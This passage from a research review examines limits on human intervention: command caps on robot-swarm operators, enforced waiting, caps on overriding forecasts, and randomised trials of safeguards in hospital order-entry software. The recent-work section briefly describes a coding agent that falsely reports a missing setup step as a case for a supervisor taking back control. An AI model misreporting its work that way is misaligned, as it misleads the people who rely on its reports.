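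### The comparison of two displays

The display in that experiment summarised each collective as a single symbol. Roundtree and colleagues compared it with a display that drew all 800 robots. The 28 operators in the experiment by Cody and colleagues used the first display, and another 28 at Oregon State University used the second. Operators were not randomly assigned to displays, so differences between the two groups may reflect the people or the procedure as well as the display. The comparison covered the bias-reducing and operator-driven models.

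| Average result | Individual robots, bias-reducing | Individual robots, operator-driven | Summary display, bias-reducing | Summary display, operator-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct difficult decisions | 66.2% | 60.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| "Investigate" commands per decision | 2.10 | 8.72 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| "Decide" commands per decision | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| "Abandon" commands per decision | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
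| Share of abandonments that hit the best site | 32.4% | 18.6% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| Repeated "abandon" commands | 1.2% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 6.5% |

Operators who saw individual robots barely improved the bias-reducing model's accuracy. The collectives were correct in 75.0% of decisions with an operator and 73.7% without one, though operators saved about half a minute per decision. In their earlier paper on the displays alone, Roundtree and colleagues reported the difference in accuracy as highly significant, but their test compared single decisions, each scored 0 or 100, with averages of ten simulated runs. The test could therefore give a significant result because the scores were distributed differently, even though their averages nearly matched. With the summary display, operators raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

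The same cap on commands would thus have affected each group differently. Blocking commands could have meant about one fewer correct decision in a hundred for operators who barely improved on the robots, and about 14 fewer for operators with the summary display. Operators with the summary display also showed greater awareness. With the bias-reducing model, they answered 90% of the experimenters' questions correctly, compared with 65% for operators who saw individual robots.

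### Would a cap on "investigate" have helped?

The 2020 advice recommends "investigate" as a command with a positive influence, and there is some reason in the data to leave it uncapped. In the original model's difficult decisions, more "investigate" commands per minute went with more success, with a correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rates and times that Cody and colleagues report imply about 1.6 "investigate" commands per difficult decision, so a limit of one would often have blocked a second. Without operators this model was right 6.8% of the time, so nearly all the successes must have come from something the operators did.

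The relationship was much weaker or absent elsewhere. With the bias-reducing model, Cody and colleagues found no link between the rate of "investigate" commands and success in difficult decisions. With the operator-driven model the correlation was −0.19, so decisions with more commands tended to go slightly worse. With the same model and the display of individual robots, Roundtree and colleagues found a correlation of +0.24 between the number of these commands and success. A high count can mean that the operator is steering well, or that the decision is going badly and the operator keeps trying to rescue it.

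These correlations do not show how a cap on commands would affect success, because every operator worked without one. Suppose that in half of all difficult decisions the operator is free to pay attention, issues four "investigate" commands and succeeds 80% of the time. In the other half, the operator is busy with another collective, issues none and succeeds 30% of the time. Commands and success would be strongly correlated. A cap of two would greatly reduce success if the third and fourth commands were essential. It would not reduce success if the first two were enough, or if success came from a well-timed "decide" that only an attentive operator could give. The recorded data would be identical in all three cases.

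Skill could produce the same pattern if good operators both issued more commands and chose better sites. In the original model's difficult decisions, operators who scored higher on a mental rotation test succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.36. The analysis also treated the 336 decisions as independent observations, although 28 people made 12 each, so it overstates the statistical significance of the results.

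The experiments provide much more evidence about the decision model and the display, which varied, than about the 30% threshold and the cancel button, which were the same for every operator.

### A cap of one "decide"

A limit of one "decide" command per decision would rarely have blocked an operator. Operators issued the command about once per decision when the model required it, and at most about half as often when the collective could finish alone. With the summary display and the operator-driven model, they issued an average of 1.03 "decide" commands per decision. That average and its spread are consistent with a second command in about one decision in twenty.

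The system already enforced such a limit, because an accepted "decide" command was final. Any extra command must have followed a refusal or had no effect. If refused commands counted towards the cap, an operator whose command was refused at 29% support could not issue it again. With the operator-driven model, the collective would then have no way to choose a site. A cap would therefore have to count only accepted commands, which would change nothing in this system.

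### The 30% threshold in operation

In the operator-driven model, the operator supplied most of the support that the threshold measured. Six "investigate" commands would supply all 60 robots. Operators with the summary display used 4.7 per decision, and robots that found the site by themselves presumably made up the difference. Operators who saw individual robots used 8.7. Robots sometimes drop a site when they recheck it, so some of these commands may have replaced robots that did.

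Nearly every decision with this model ended in a "decide" command that had passed the threshold. Even so, 39% of the difficult decisions ended at a site that was not the best when operators saw individual robots, compared with 11.5% when they saw the summary display. These errors did little harm in this task because the other sites were not much worse. On a scale from 67 to 100, the sites chosen in difficult decisions averaged 88 with the display of individual robots and 93 with the summary display.

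With the original model, the threshold may have blocked good commands. Without an operator's help, the robots took 3.2 minutes to make a difficult decision and gathered around the wrong site 93% of the time. An operator who spotted the best site could not choose it until 60 robots supported it, which could take up to six "investigate" commands. Meanwhile, support for another site was growing towards the 100 robots that would decide the outcome. Operators got the best site chosen in a little more than half of these decisions, and a lower threshold might have let them succeed more often. However, the best site in a difficult decision is the farthest away, so robots tend to find it last, and a lower threshold would also have let operators commit to a nearby site before the best one appeared on the screen.

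One possible fix is to count only the robots that came to support a site without the operator's help, which would make the threshold an independent check on the operator's judgment. With the original model, though, this would have prevented most of the operators' successful corrections, because the robots rarely favoured the best site by themselves. The fix therefore suits a collective that is usually right, such as one with the bias-reducing model. Neither group of researchers tried a different threshold or reported how many "decide" commands the software refused, so the choice of 30% has no experimental support.

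### "Abandon" and the cancel button

With the bias-reducing model and the summary display, the best site accounted for an average of 44% of each operator's abandonments. The 44% must be a share of abandonments, because operators abandoned too few sites for it to be a share of all decisions. Abandoning one of four sites at random would mean abandoning the best one about 25% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain the result.

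Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators were overloaded, or that they misread a site's value because the summary display used only half of the site's symbol to show it. Some "abandon" commands may also have been correct. Operators had been told to prevent two collectives from moving to the same site, and the collectives' search areas overlapped, so an operator could have made one collective abandon the best site to leave it for another. The published percentages do not separate these cases from errors, so they don't show how many "abandon" commands were harmful.

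Repeated "abandon" commands were uncommon. With the bias-reducing model, the typical operator never repeated one, although repeats reached 25% for a few operators in difficult decisions. Roundtree and colleagues blame a display fault that left a site's support figures visible after it was abandoned. This may be part of the reason, but both displays had the fault, and repeats were several times as common with the operator-driven model as with the bias-reducing model on the same screens. With the operator-driven model and the display of individual robots, repeats made up 13.3% of abandonments in difficult decisions. Operators using the operator-driven model were also less likely to have the window with a site's support figures open when they abandoned it (8% to 27% of the time, compared with 24% to 34%). If leftover support figures were the main cause, the window would more naturally have been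 open more often with that model.

Another explanation, from Cody and colleagues, is that operators may not have noticed whether a command had gone through. The screen showed active and completed commands in a single list, marked with green and red circles respectively, and the researchers suggest using separate lists or written labels. Roundtree and colleagues also suggest keeping a site selected after each command to save clicks, but that would make accidental repeats easier because an operator could reissue a command without selecting the site again.

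It is hard to tell how often a cap of one "abandon" command per decision would have stopped operators from ruling out a second bad site, because two of the published counts conflict. Operators with the summary display and the operator-driven model issued 0.17 "abandon" commands per decision, or about two in 12 decisions. Yet the same operators abandoned sites that already had 10% support an average of five times. The researchers could not match these abandonments to particular decisions, so the per-decision count probably omits some. One operator made 18 abandonments in 12 decisions, so at least some decisions involved more than one.

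To cancel an "abandon" command, an operator had to select it in an on-screen list and press a button before the collective reached its decision. The entry then disappeared. Cancelling would work for slips, such as confusing the Roman numerals for collectives with the ordinary numbers for sites, which operators who saw individual robots often did. An entry such as "Collective I: Abandon Target 3" could alert them to the error. It would do little for an operator who had misread a site's value, because the entry would look correct. Neither group of researchers reported how often operators cancelled a command, which would have given the first indication of whether the wrong abandonments were slips that operators caught or mistakes that they never noticed.

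## Experiments that restrict how much, or when, an operator may intervene

Operators in the four-collective task had no cap on commands. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) varied how much influence operators had over simulated robots that also made best-of-n decisions as honeybees do. The operator could only place beacons, which are temporary markers on the map that attract robots, and could not order the robots to choose a site.

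### A weak beacon and a strong beacon

The weak beacon affects only robots that are already exploring. A robot that comes within the beacon's radius turns towards its centre with probability 0.8. The strong beacon does the same, and also sends some of the robots waiting in the hub in its direction. Those robots ignore every site outside its radius. Few robots are still exploring late in a decision, so the weak beacon matters mostly at the start, while the strong one keeps some effect until the collective settles.

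Ashcraft and colleagues first tried the beacons with a scripted operator who had a report, possibly false, about which site was best. The operator kept placing beacons on that site whatever the robots found. The strong beacon let the operator push the collective to any site on the map, however poor. With the weak beacon, the collective chose the best site more often despite the bad advice. In another simulation, the operator knew about the best site but not the traps surrounding it. The traps destroyed at least 80% of the robots with the strong beacon and at most 21% with the weak one.

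The scripted operator never changed course, so these runs measure how much damage strong influence allows. A person who noticed that robots were failing to return might have stopped.

Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, had already made the general case for limiting an operator's influence. A robot collective can survive the loss of many members, but an operator with full control becomes a single point of failure. They proposed that the robots treat the operator's input as additional information and weigh it by their usual rules. In their simulations, most of a 100-robot collective committed to the best site without help in eight of ten environments. In the other two, only 3% and 9% of the robots did, and about 70% committed to a worse site. These results suggest that a limit protecting the collective in the first eight environments would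 also hinder an operator trying to correct it in the other two.

### An automatic limit that helped scripted operators but not people

Ashcraft and colleagues then built a usage limit that adjusts itself. When a strong beacon calls robots out of the hub, a software module lets only one to five of them leave in that direction, depending on the beacon's distance. It sends no more until robots come back from there, so if the first ones fly into a trap and never return, no others follow.

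The module helped the collective choose the best site with two scripted operators. One kept placing beacons on the site that looked best on the initial map, and the other changed its target as robots reported back. With the first operator, the collective chose the best site in 52% of runs with the module and 33% to 34% without it. With the second, it did so in 63% of runs with the module and 42% to 46% without it.

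The researchers next recruited 36 people, 30 of them students, and gave them all the strong beacon. Twelve could place eight beacons at once, twelve could place one at a time, and twelve could place one at a time with the module switched on. Each beacon lasted about seven seconds. Everyone supervised 100 robots through three decisions of up to 16 minutes each. One decision came with an accurate map, one with a map that left out the best site, and one with a map that gave most or all of the sites the wrong value. The researchers rotated the order of the maps. The table shows how often the collective chose the best site.

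| Limit on the operator | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong values | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons at once | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| One beacon at a time | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61% |
| One beacon, with the module | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 50% |

Without an operator, the collective chose the best site 34% of the time in these environments, so on average people helped under every limit. But they did worst with the module that had helped the scripted operators most. People did best with one beacon at a time when their map was accurate and with eight when it was faulty, although the earlier simulations had suggested that a misinformed operator with strong influence was the most dangerous kind.

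Ashcraft and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the extra beacons. People with eight were more inclined to explore and to check whether the map was right, whereas the scripted operators only ever pushed towards the site they currently believed to be best. Because people also used beacons to gather information, a limit that prevented bad steering also kept them from discovering that the map was wrong.

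When the map was accurate and operators had eight beacons, the collective failed to choose the best site six times, and in four of those cases it had not chosen any site when time ran out. Operators can prevent agreement by scattering beacons over many sites or by constantly pushing for one site. Across all maps, the collective failed to settle on a site in 7 of 36 decisions with eight beacons, 1 of 36 with one beacon and 6 of 36 with the module. The failures with the module occurred because it left operators with too little influence to break a tie between two sites of similar value.

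People also restrained themselves to some extent. Those with eight beacons could have placed about 67 a minute but placed 19.5 on average, and those with one could have placed about eight a minute but placed 4.9.

The differences between limits are less certain than they look in the table, because each cell is based on 12 decisions. The limit had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.29), but its interaction with the quality of the map was significant (p = 0.02). Only one comparison between two limits on the same map was significant, with eight beacons doing better than the module when the map showed wrong values. The researchers made 36 pairwise comparisons, and about two would come out significant by chance if there were no real differences.

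*Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* (Grosh and Goodrich, 2020) uses a rule closer to the 2020 advice of one "abandon" per decision. Its simulated operators can promote a site, which robots ignore about two thirds of the time, or issue a veto, which robots must obey. Each operator has only one veto per run, so a veto can delay a decision without giving the operator complete control. The simulations compared ways of organising several operators and used the same veto rule in every run, so they do not show whether one veto works better than two.

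### Why waiting can help

The case for a waiting period rests on neglect benevolence, the finding that a collective can perform better if the operator leaves it alone for a while before the next command. Independent robots, by contrast, are usually assumed to perform worse the longer they go unattended. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, sets it out for a system with known dynamics, a performance measure such as the time taken to reach a goal, a single human input and a set of goal states. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if there are states in which giving the input immediately makes performance worse than giving it later.

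Nagavalli and colleagues proved that this happens in a class of linear systems and devised an algorithm that calculates the best time for the input. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In such a system, the rate of change is a fixed linear function of the state and the input, and the system settles if left alone. The proof shows that every such system has moments when intervening is harmful, but not that waiting is usually better.

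An invented example with a single robot shows how this can happen. The robot's speed towards its destination is 0.1 per second times the remaining distance, so it slows down as it gets close. It has just left 0 metres for 10 metres when the operator decides it should go to 6 metres instead. The robot counts as having arrived once it is within 10 centimetres of 6 metres and stays within that distance.

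| Operator sends the new command after | Robot arrives after |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 35.3 seconds |
| 9.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 43.7 seconds |

If the operator acts at once, the robot slows down as it approaches 6 metres and takes a long time to cover the last stretch. If the operator waits, the robot is still travelling quickly towards 10 metres when it reaches 6, and a command at that moment stops it there. If the operator waits until 15 seconds, the robot has already passed 6 metres and has to turn back.

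The example also shows the difficulty with a fixed waiting period. A compulsory wait of 5 seconds would save 5.6 seconds here, but one of 15 seconds would add 2.8 seconds. The right wait depends on where the robot is, which a timer doesn't measure, so Nagavalli and colleagues suggest automated aids that calculate for the operator when to intervene.

Sycara gives examples in which a group of robots does better if the operator waits. In one, the robots are changing formation, and the best time for the operator's input is 20.6 seconds; an input at 10.0 seconds comes too early. In another, an immediate command splits the group and only four robots reach the goal, but all of them reach it if the command comes later. She adds that some deadlines can be met only if the operator delays.

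People can partly learn when to intervene. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people learned to approximate the best moment to change the robots' formation. Displays that made the robots' progress towards agreement easier to see could improve their timing. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, report that people in that study almost always acted too early. A short compulsory wait would at least shift their timing in the right direction.

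Li and colleagues tried offering help, a milder measure than enforcing a wait, but had little success. They gave 11 of 21 participants a tool that worked out the best order of behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering together, for durations the user supplied. Those participants used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, and their robots' paths were not significantly shorter than those of the other ten. The tool took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes seemed to ignore obvious obstacles.

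### A communication delay as an enforced wait

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm missed targets. Each robot received a new heading with a slight error, then repeatedly averaged its direction with its neighbours' until they agreed, and every new heading disturbed this agreement.

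Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so participants saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed each robot's predicted position.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands issued | Connectedness of the robots |
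|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

The last column is a standard graph-theory measure of how well a network holds together, and higher is better. With the delay, operators issued 36% fewer commands and the robots stayed closer together, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. But operators also found significantly fewer targets. The delay both made operators wait and left them with out-of-date information, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

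The condition with prediction comes closest to separating them, because it compensated for much of the outdated information but kept the slower pace. In this condition, operators issued 32% fewer commands than without a delay and found 5% fewer targets, though the difference in targets was not significant. Waiting seems to have done little harm, but its only clear benefit was that the robots held together better.

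Even with the delay, operators often told the robots to keep a set distance from one another before they could see the result of their last heading command. Only 27% of these spacing commands came more than 20 seconds after the heading command in the delayed condition, a share not significantly different from that without a delay. Operators who used spacing commands more often had more cohesive groups but larger errors in direction. They found about as many targets as the others, so a single waiting time for all commands might have disrupted a strategy that worked.

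### When more control makes things worse

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, studied a search task in which robots could spread out by themselves or go to points the operator chose. In complex environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human influence was necessary, but too much reduced performance. Roundtree and colleagues explain that with too much control, the automation never had a chance to operate. They also describe an earlier foraging study in which fully autonomous robots did best in simple environments and human direction worked best in complex ones.

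Operators in the 2013 task largely chose how much control to use, so the decline beyond that point is weaker evidence for a cap than it appears. An operator may intervene more because the search is already going badly, as with the "investigate" command in the four-collective task.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues instead assigned how much control players had over three simulated drones. Sixteen people collected treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them, and the drones warned them of people nearby. In different rounds the drones followed paths the player drew, covered areas the player marked, chose where to look by themselves, or combined the player's marks with their own priorities. Another condition had no drones. Half the players were novices, who had played video games for less than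 1,000 hours.

Novices did best when the drones were fully autonomous, equivalent to a usage limit of zero. Experienced players did marginally better when the drones combined autonomy with human instructions. This combination also reduced the number of instructions people gave. Every instruction took attention away from escaping the adversaries, so the best limit probably depends on the operator's other work as well as on skill. Each group had eight people, so the difference between novices and experienced players needs to be replicated.

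### Limits on adjusting a forecast

Forecasting experiments have restricted overrides much more directly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict the percentile, from 1 to 100, that each of 20 real high-school students had achieved on a standardised mathematics test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

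In one study, people chose whether to use a model's forecasts, under different limits on changing them. Some could change none of the 20 forecasts, some could change any 10 by as much as they liked (a quota), and some could change all 20 by up to 10 percentiles each (a size cap). Only 32% chose the model when they could change nothing, compared with about three quarters under either limit. In a second study, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, and about 70% chose one they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People wanted some control over the forecasts, but the amount seemed to matter little to them.

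They also predicted more accurately when they could adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it. A tight cap on the size of adjustments limits how much they can raise or lower the model's error. If each change is at most 2 percentiles, no single error can change by more than 2, so a model with an average error of 17.5 will end up between 15.5 and 19.5. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

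The benefit came from people accepting a model that they would otherwise have rejected altogether. An operator of a robot collective normally can't reject the automation, so this benefit may not carry over to robotics. The experiment also used a model that forecast better than the participants did, which is when a cap on human changes is safest.

### Overrides that helped and overrides that hurt

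*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could change the computer's predictions. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, and small ones often made forecasts less accurate, so a size cap would have blocked the most useful changes while allowing the least useful. Planners probably made large changes when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when they were merely tinkering.

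De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the details of the call and other records, so they could often sense that something was wrong. A hard stop on overrides would have forced them to act on the errors.

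Other field evidence favours the algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations made worse hires, judged by how long the employees stayed. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override an algorithm's stock decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for established and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past sales are least useful for predicting future sales.

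Whether an override helps depends on who has better information about that case at that moment, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and an operator overrides 10 of the 100, including 7 that the algorithm got wrong. The number of correct decisions rises to 94, even if the operator would have done worse than the algorithm on the full 100. An operator who overrode 10 at random would lower it to 82 on average.

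A cap of three overrides would reduce the first operator's average gain from 4 to 1.2 and the second operator's average loss from 8 to 2.4, cutting both by 70%, if each used them in the same way as before. A cap does better only if operators save their overrides for the cases they are surest about and are more often right in those cases. That is doubtful for people supervising robots. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, found that operators changed the robots' degree of autonomy when their trust in them was low, but low trust doesn't mean that an operator's judgement is better than the robots'.

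Better information isn't enough either when commands disturb the robots. In the experiment by Ashcraft and colleagues, operators with an accurate map knew where the best site was, but those with eight beacons still did worse than those with one, because too many interventions stopped the robots from agreeing. Operators with a faulty map needed more beacons to find out what was true. A sensible limit would therefore make it easy to gather information but harder to repeat an order before the robots have had time to respond to it.

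### Recent work

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared capped or delayed intervention with free intervention by people supervising robots or AI agents. The 2026 checkpoint experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest, but it compared two schedules of checks. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) lists principles for interfaces and warns that full human control cancels the robots' autonomy. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) is a conceptual paper on making AI systems easier to intervene in, and argues that organisations have to support interventions through management as well as design.

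*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models the timing of intervention mathematically. In its example, a coding agent tries to read a file at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. It later reports that a setup step is missing when the code it has inspected contains that step. The supervisor could take over after the first error, check later claims more closely or let the agent carry on. In the model, the supervisor chooses how much effort to spend on checking and how readily to take control from the agent or hand it back. AI suggestions still enter the work after a person takes over, so errors remain possible.

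## Randomised trials of confirmations, hard stops and limits in hospital software

Clinicians in many hospitals order drugs, scans and tests through software called computerised physician order entry. A wrong order can injure a patient, and a large hospital system handles millions of orders a year. Because the software can show different versions of a screen to different clinicians, researchers have randomly assigned thousands of working clinicians to different safeguards, far more than in any experiment with robot operators.

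Unlike an autonomous system, hospital ordering software does not pursue a goal or change course while the clinician is busy. It passes the order to pharmacists and nurses, who can question it before the patient receives anything. Many orders can also wait an hour, so a delay usually matters less to a clinician than to someone directing drones. The errors are more alike, since a clinician looking after many patients may send a sensible order to the wrong one, much as operators in the four-collective experiment confused the numbers of collectives and sites. Findings about whether people read a prompt or work around a block probably carry over to robotics better than findings about the effects of a delay.

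### Counting errors by their reversals

Clinicians report few of their own errors. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723*, from a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, cites an analysis of voluntary reports from 120 institutions. Each institution reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders over seven months.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched order records for cases where a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within 10 minutes, and placed it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. They called this sequence retract-and-reorder. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, they found 5,246 such orders in one year, or 58 in every 100,000. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of the team's research, one clinician in six had placed such an order,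 and one inpatient in 37 had an order on file that was meant for someone else.

The researchers checked the measure by phoning clinicians soon after the event, and 76.2% of the cases were real wrong-patient orders. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, give an example of a false alarm in which a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then, by coincidence, orders the same thing for the next patient.

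The larger weakness is that retract-and-reorder counts only errors that clinicians undo themselves within 10 minutes. It misses errors that they notice later, errors that a colleague cancels, and errors that nobody notices, which are the most likely to hurt someone. Spector and colleagues reply that near misses arise in the same way as harmful errors and can be up to 100 times as common, so a trial can collect enough of them to compare two safeguards. That argument is reasonable for slips such as ordering in the wrong record. But the errors that people catch within 10 minutes may be the ones that are easiest to notice, and a safeguard that only helped people notice their errors sooner would raise the count and look harmful.

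The same records contain some evidence on how long an undo needs to stay available. Spector and colleagues analysed orders that clinicians cancelled within 30 minutes and quickly replaced with the same order at a different frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. In interviews, 86% of these cases proved to be errors. Of 13,186 such corrections, 47% began within five minutes of the original order and 65% within 10. An undo that expired after five minutes would have been unavailable for more than half of these corrections, and one that lasted a few seconds, as in email, would have been unavailable for nearly all.

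### One click or retyped details

Adelman and colleagues tested the measure from May to August 2010, then used it as the outcome of a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians at a large hospital system. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders that one clinician placed for one patient. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age on opening the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. A third group had no check.

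Compared with no check, the single click significantly lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and retyping significantly lowered them by 41%. Clinicians averaged more than 200 sessions each, so those with a check had time to get used to it.

In the earlier formula for the value of a prompt, these results give a catch rate d of about 0.16 for the click and 0.41 for retyping, both below the 0.5 in the invented example. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because about a quarter of the events counted are false alarms, which an identity check would not prevent. If the checks had no effect on false alarms, the click prevented about 21% of the real errors and retyping about 54%.

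Interviews with the clinicians help explain why retyping worked better. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions caused 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, while clicking the neighbouring name in a list, which early research had blamed, caused only 10.6%. In a typical case, a doctor about to order a drug for one patient might open another patient's record to answer a nurse's question, then place the order without switching back. Because the doctor still has the first patient in mind, typing that patient's initials and age exposes the mismatch. A doctor who copies the details from the screen instead has at least had to read them, whereas a doctor can click a button under the wrong patient's name without looking at the name.

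Retyping also takes time. Staff at a hospital that adopted a similar check needed about six seconds per session at first and about four once they knew it well. In a later trial, about 90 in every 100,000 sessions contained a wrong-patient order. At that rate, with a six-second check, clinicians would spend about 167 hours retyping over 100,000 sessions and prevent wrong-patient orders in about 37 of them, or about 4.5 hours of retyping for each of the 37.

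Clinicians had caught every error in that count themselves, so the 4.5 hours mostly save them from making a correction. If errors that reach the patient are 100 times rarer, and the check prevents them in the same proportion, avoiding one takes about 450 hours. That much time may be justified for a drug that could kill if given to the wrong patient, but hardly for a routine blood test. Retyping is therefore easiest to justify where a system can require it only for dangerous orders. The trial required it in every session, so it did not test this selective use.

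### A limit of one open record

Letting clinicians open only one record at a time is an obvious remedy for orders placed in the wrong record after an interruption. In 2016 the US government's safety guide on patient identification recommended this limit, based on expert opinion and on interviews, including those in the 2013 study, in which clinicians described switching between records and staying in the wrong one. Practice varied widely, and Kannampallil, Manning and colleagues (2017) noted in *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders* that hospitals often chose the number of open records by anecdote or preference.

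*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of the limit at a large health system in New York. From October 2015 to April 2017, 1,669 clinicians could open one record at a time and 1,687 could open up to four. They placed 12.1 million orders for 543,490 patients in about 4.5 million sessions. The outcome was the share of sessions with a wrong-patient order, again counted by retract-and-reorder.

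| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, limit of one record | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, up to four records | Share of sessions in the four-record group with only one record open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no significant difference overall or in any setting. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.20.

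The limit could change behaviour in only a third of sessions, which restricts what this result can prove. In the other two thirds, clinicians who were free to open four records had only one open (last column of the table). The confidence interval includes an overall reduction of 10%. If errors were spread evenly across sessions and the whole reduction came from the sessions where the limit applied, errors in those sessions would have fallen by about 30%. Such an effect should be easiest to see in the emergency department, where the limit affected about two thirds of sessions, but the difference there was only about 2%.

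The interviews also suggest why the limit might fail even where it applies. An interrupted clinician who can open only one record has to close the first patient's record to open the second, and can forget to switch back just as easily as with several records open. The limit does not prevent interruptions, and nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to check whose record is open.

The limit also caused problems. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians in restricted systems who borrowed a colleague's log-in or gave spoken orders to keep up with their work. A borrowed log-in puts the wrong name on an order, and a spoken order bypasses the software. If clinicians did this during the trial, the count would have missed any error that they made under one log-in and corrected under another,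 because it includes only errors that the same clinician makes and corrects. Weatherford and colleagues, who were revising the safety guide, removed the recommendation because of the trial and several non-randomised studies.

Like the proposed cap on "abandon" commands, this limit was a sensible-sounding but untested response to errors that people had made. A trial covering 12 million orders later found that it probably didn't help.

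### Changing the screen instead

Displaying a patient's photograph may achieve some of the gains of retyping without interrupting anyone. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, 2020) studied 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, 2024) found that a photograph was associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event, about the same as the effect of retyping.

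More distinctive patient names can also reduce errors. Hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson", so a ward's list could have several nearly identical entries. Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% in a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit after it added the mother's first name to the baby's, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson".

These studies are weaker evidence than the trials. The newborn study compared the unit before and after the change, and other things may have changed at the same time. Patients with a photograph on file may also differ from those without one, for instance because they arrived less urgently. But a photograph adds no step to the order and no prompt for clinicians to become habituated to, so it could be more worthwhile than six seconds of typing even if its true effect is smaller. This supports Roundtree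 and colleagues' suggestion to correct the support figures for abandoned sites.

### A near hard stop on a dangerous pair of drugs

A wrong-patient order is usually a slip, but a clinician who knowingly prescribes two drugs that interact badly is more likely to be making a mistake or to have a good reason. The software cannot easily distinguish these two cases. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's randomised trial of a block on prescribing the two together at two hospitals in Philadelphia.

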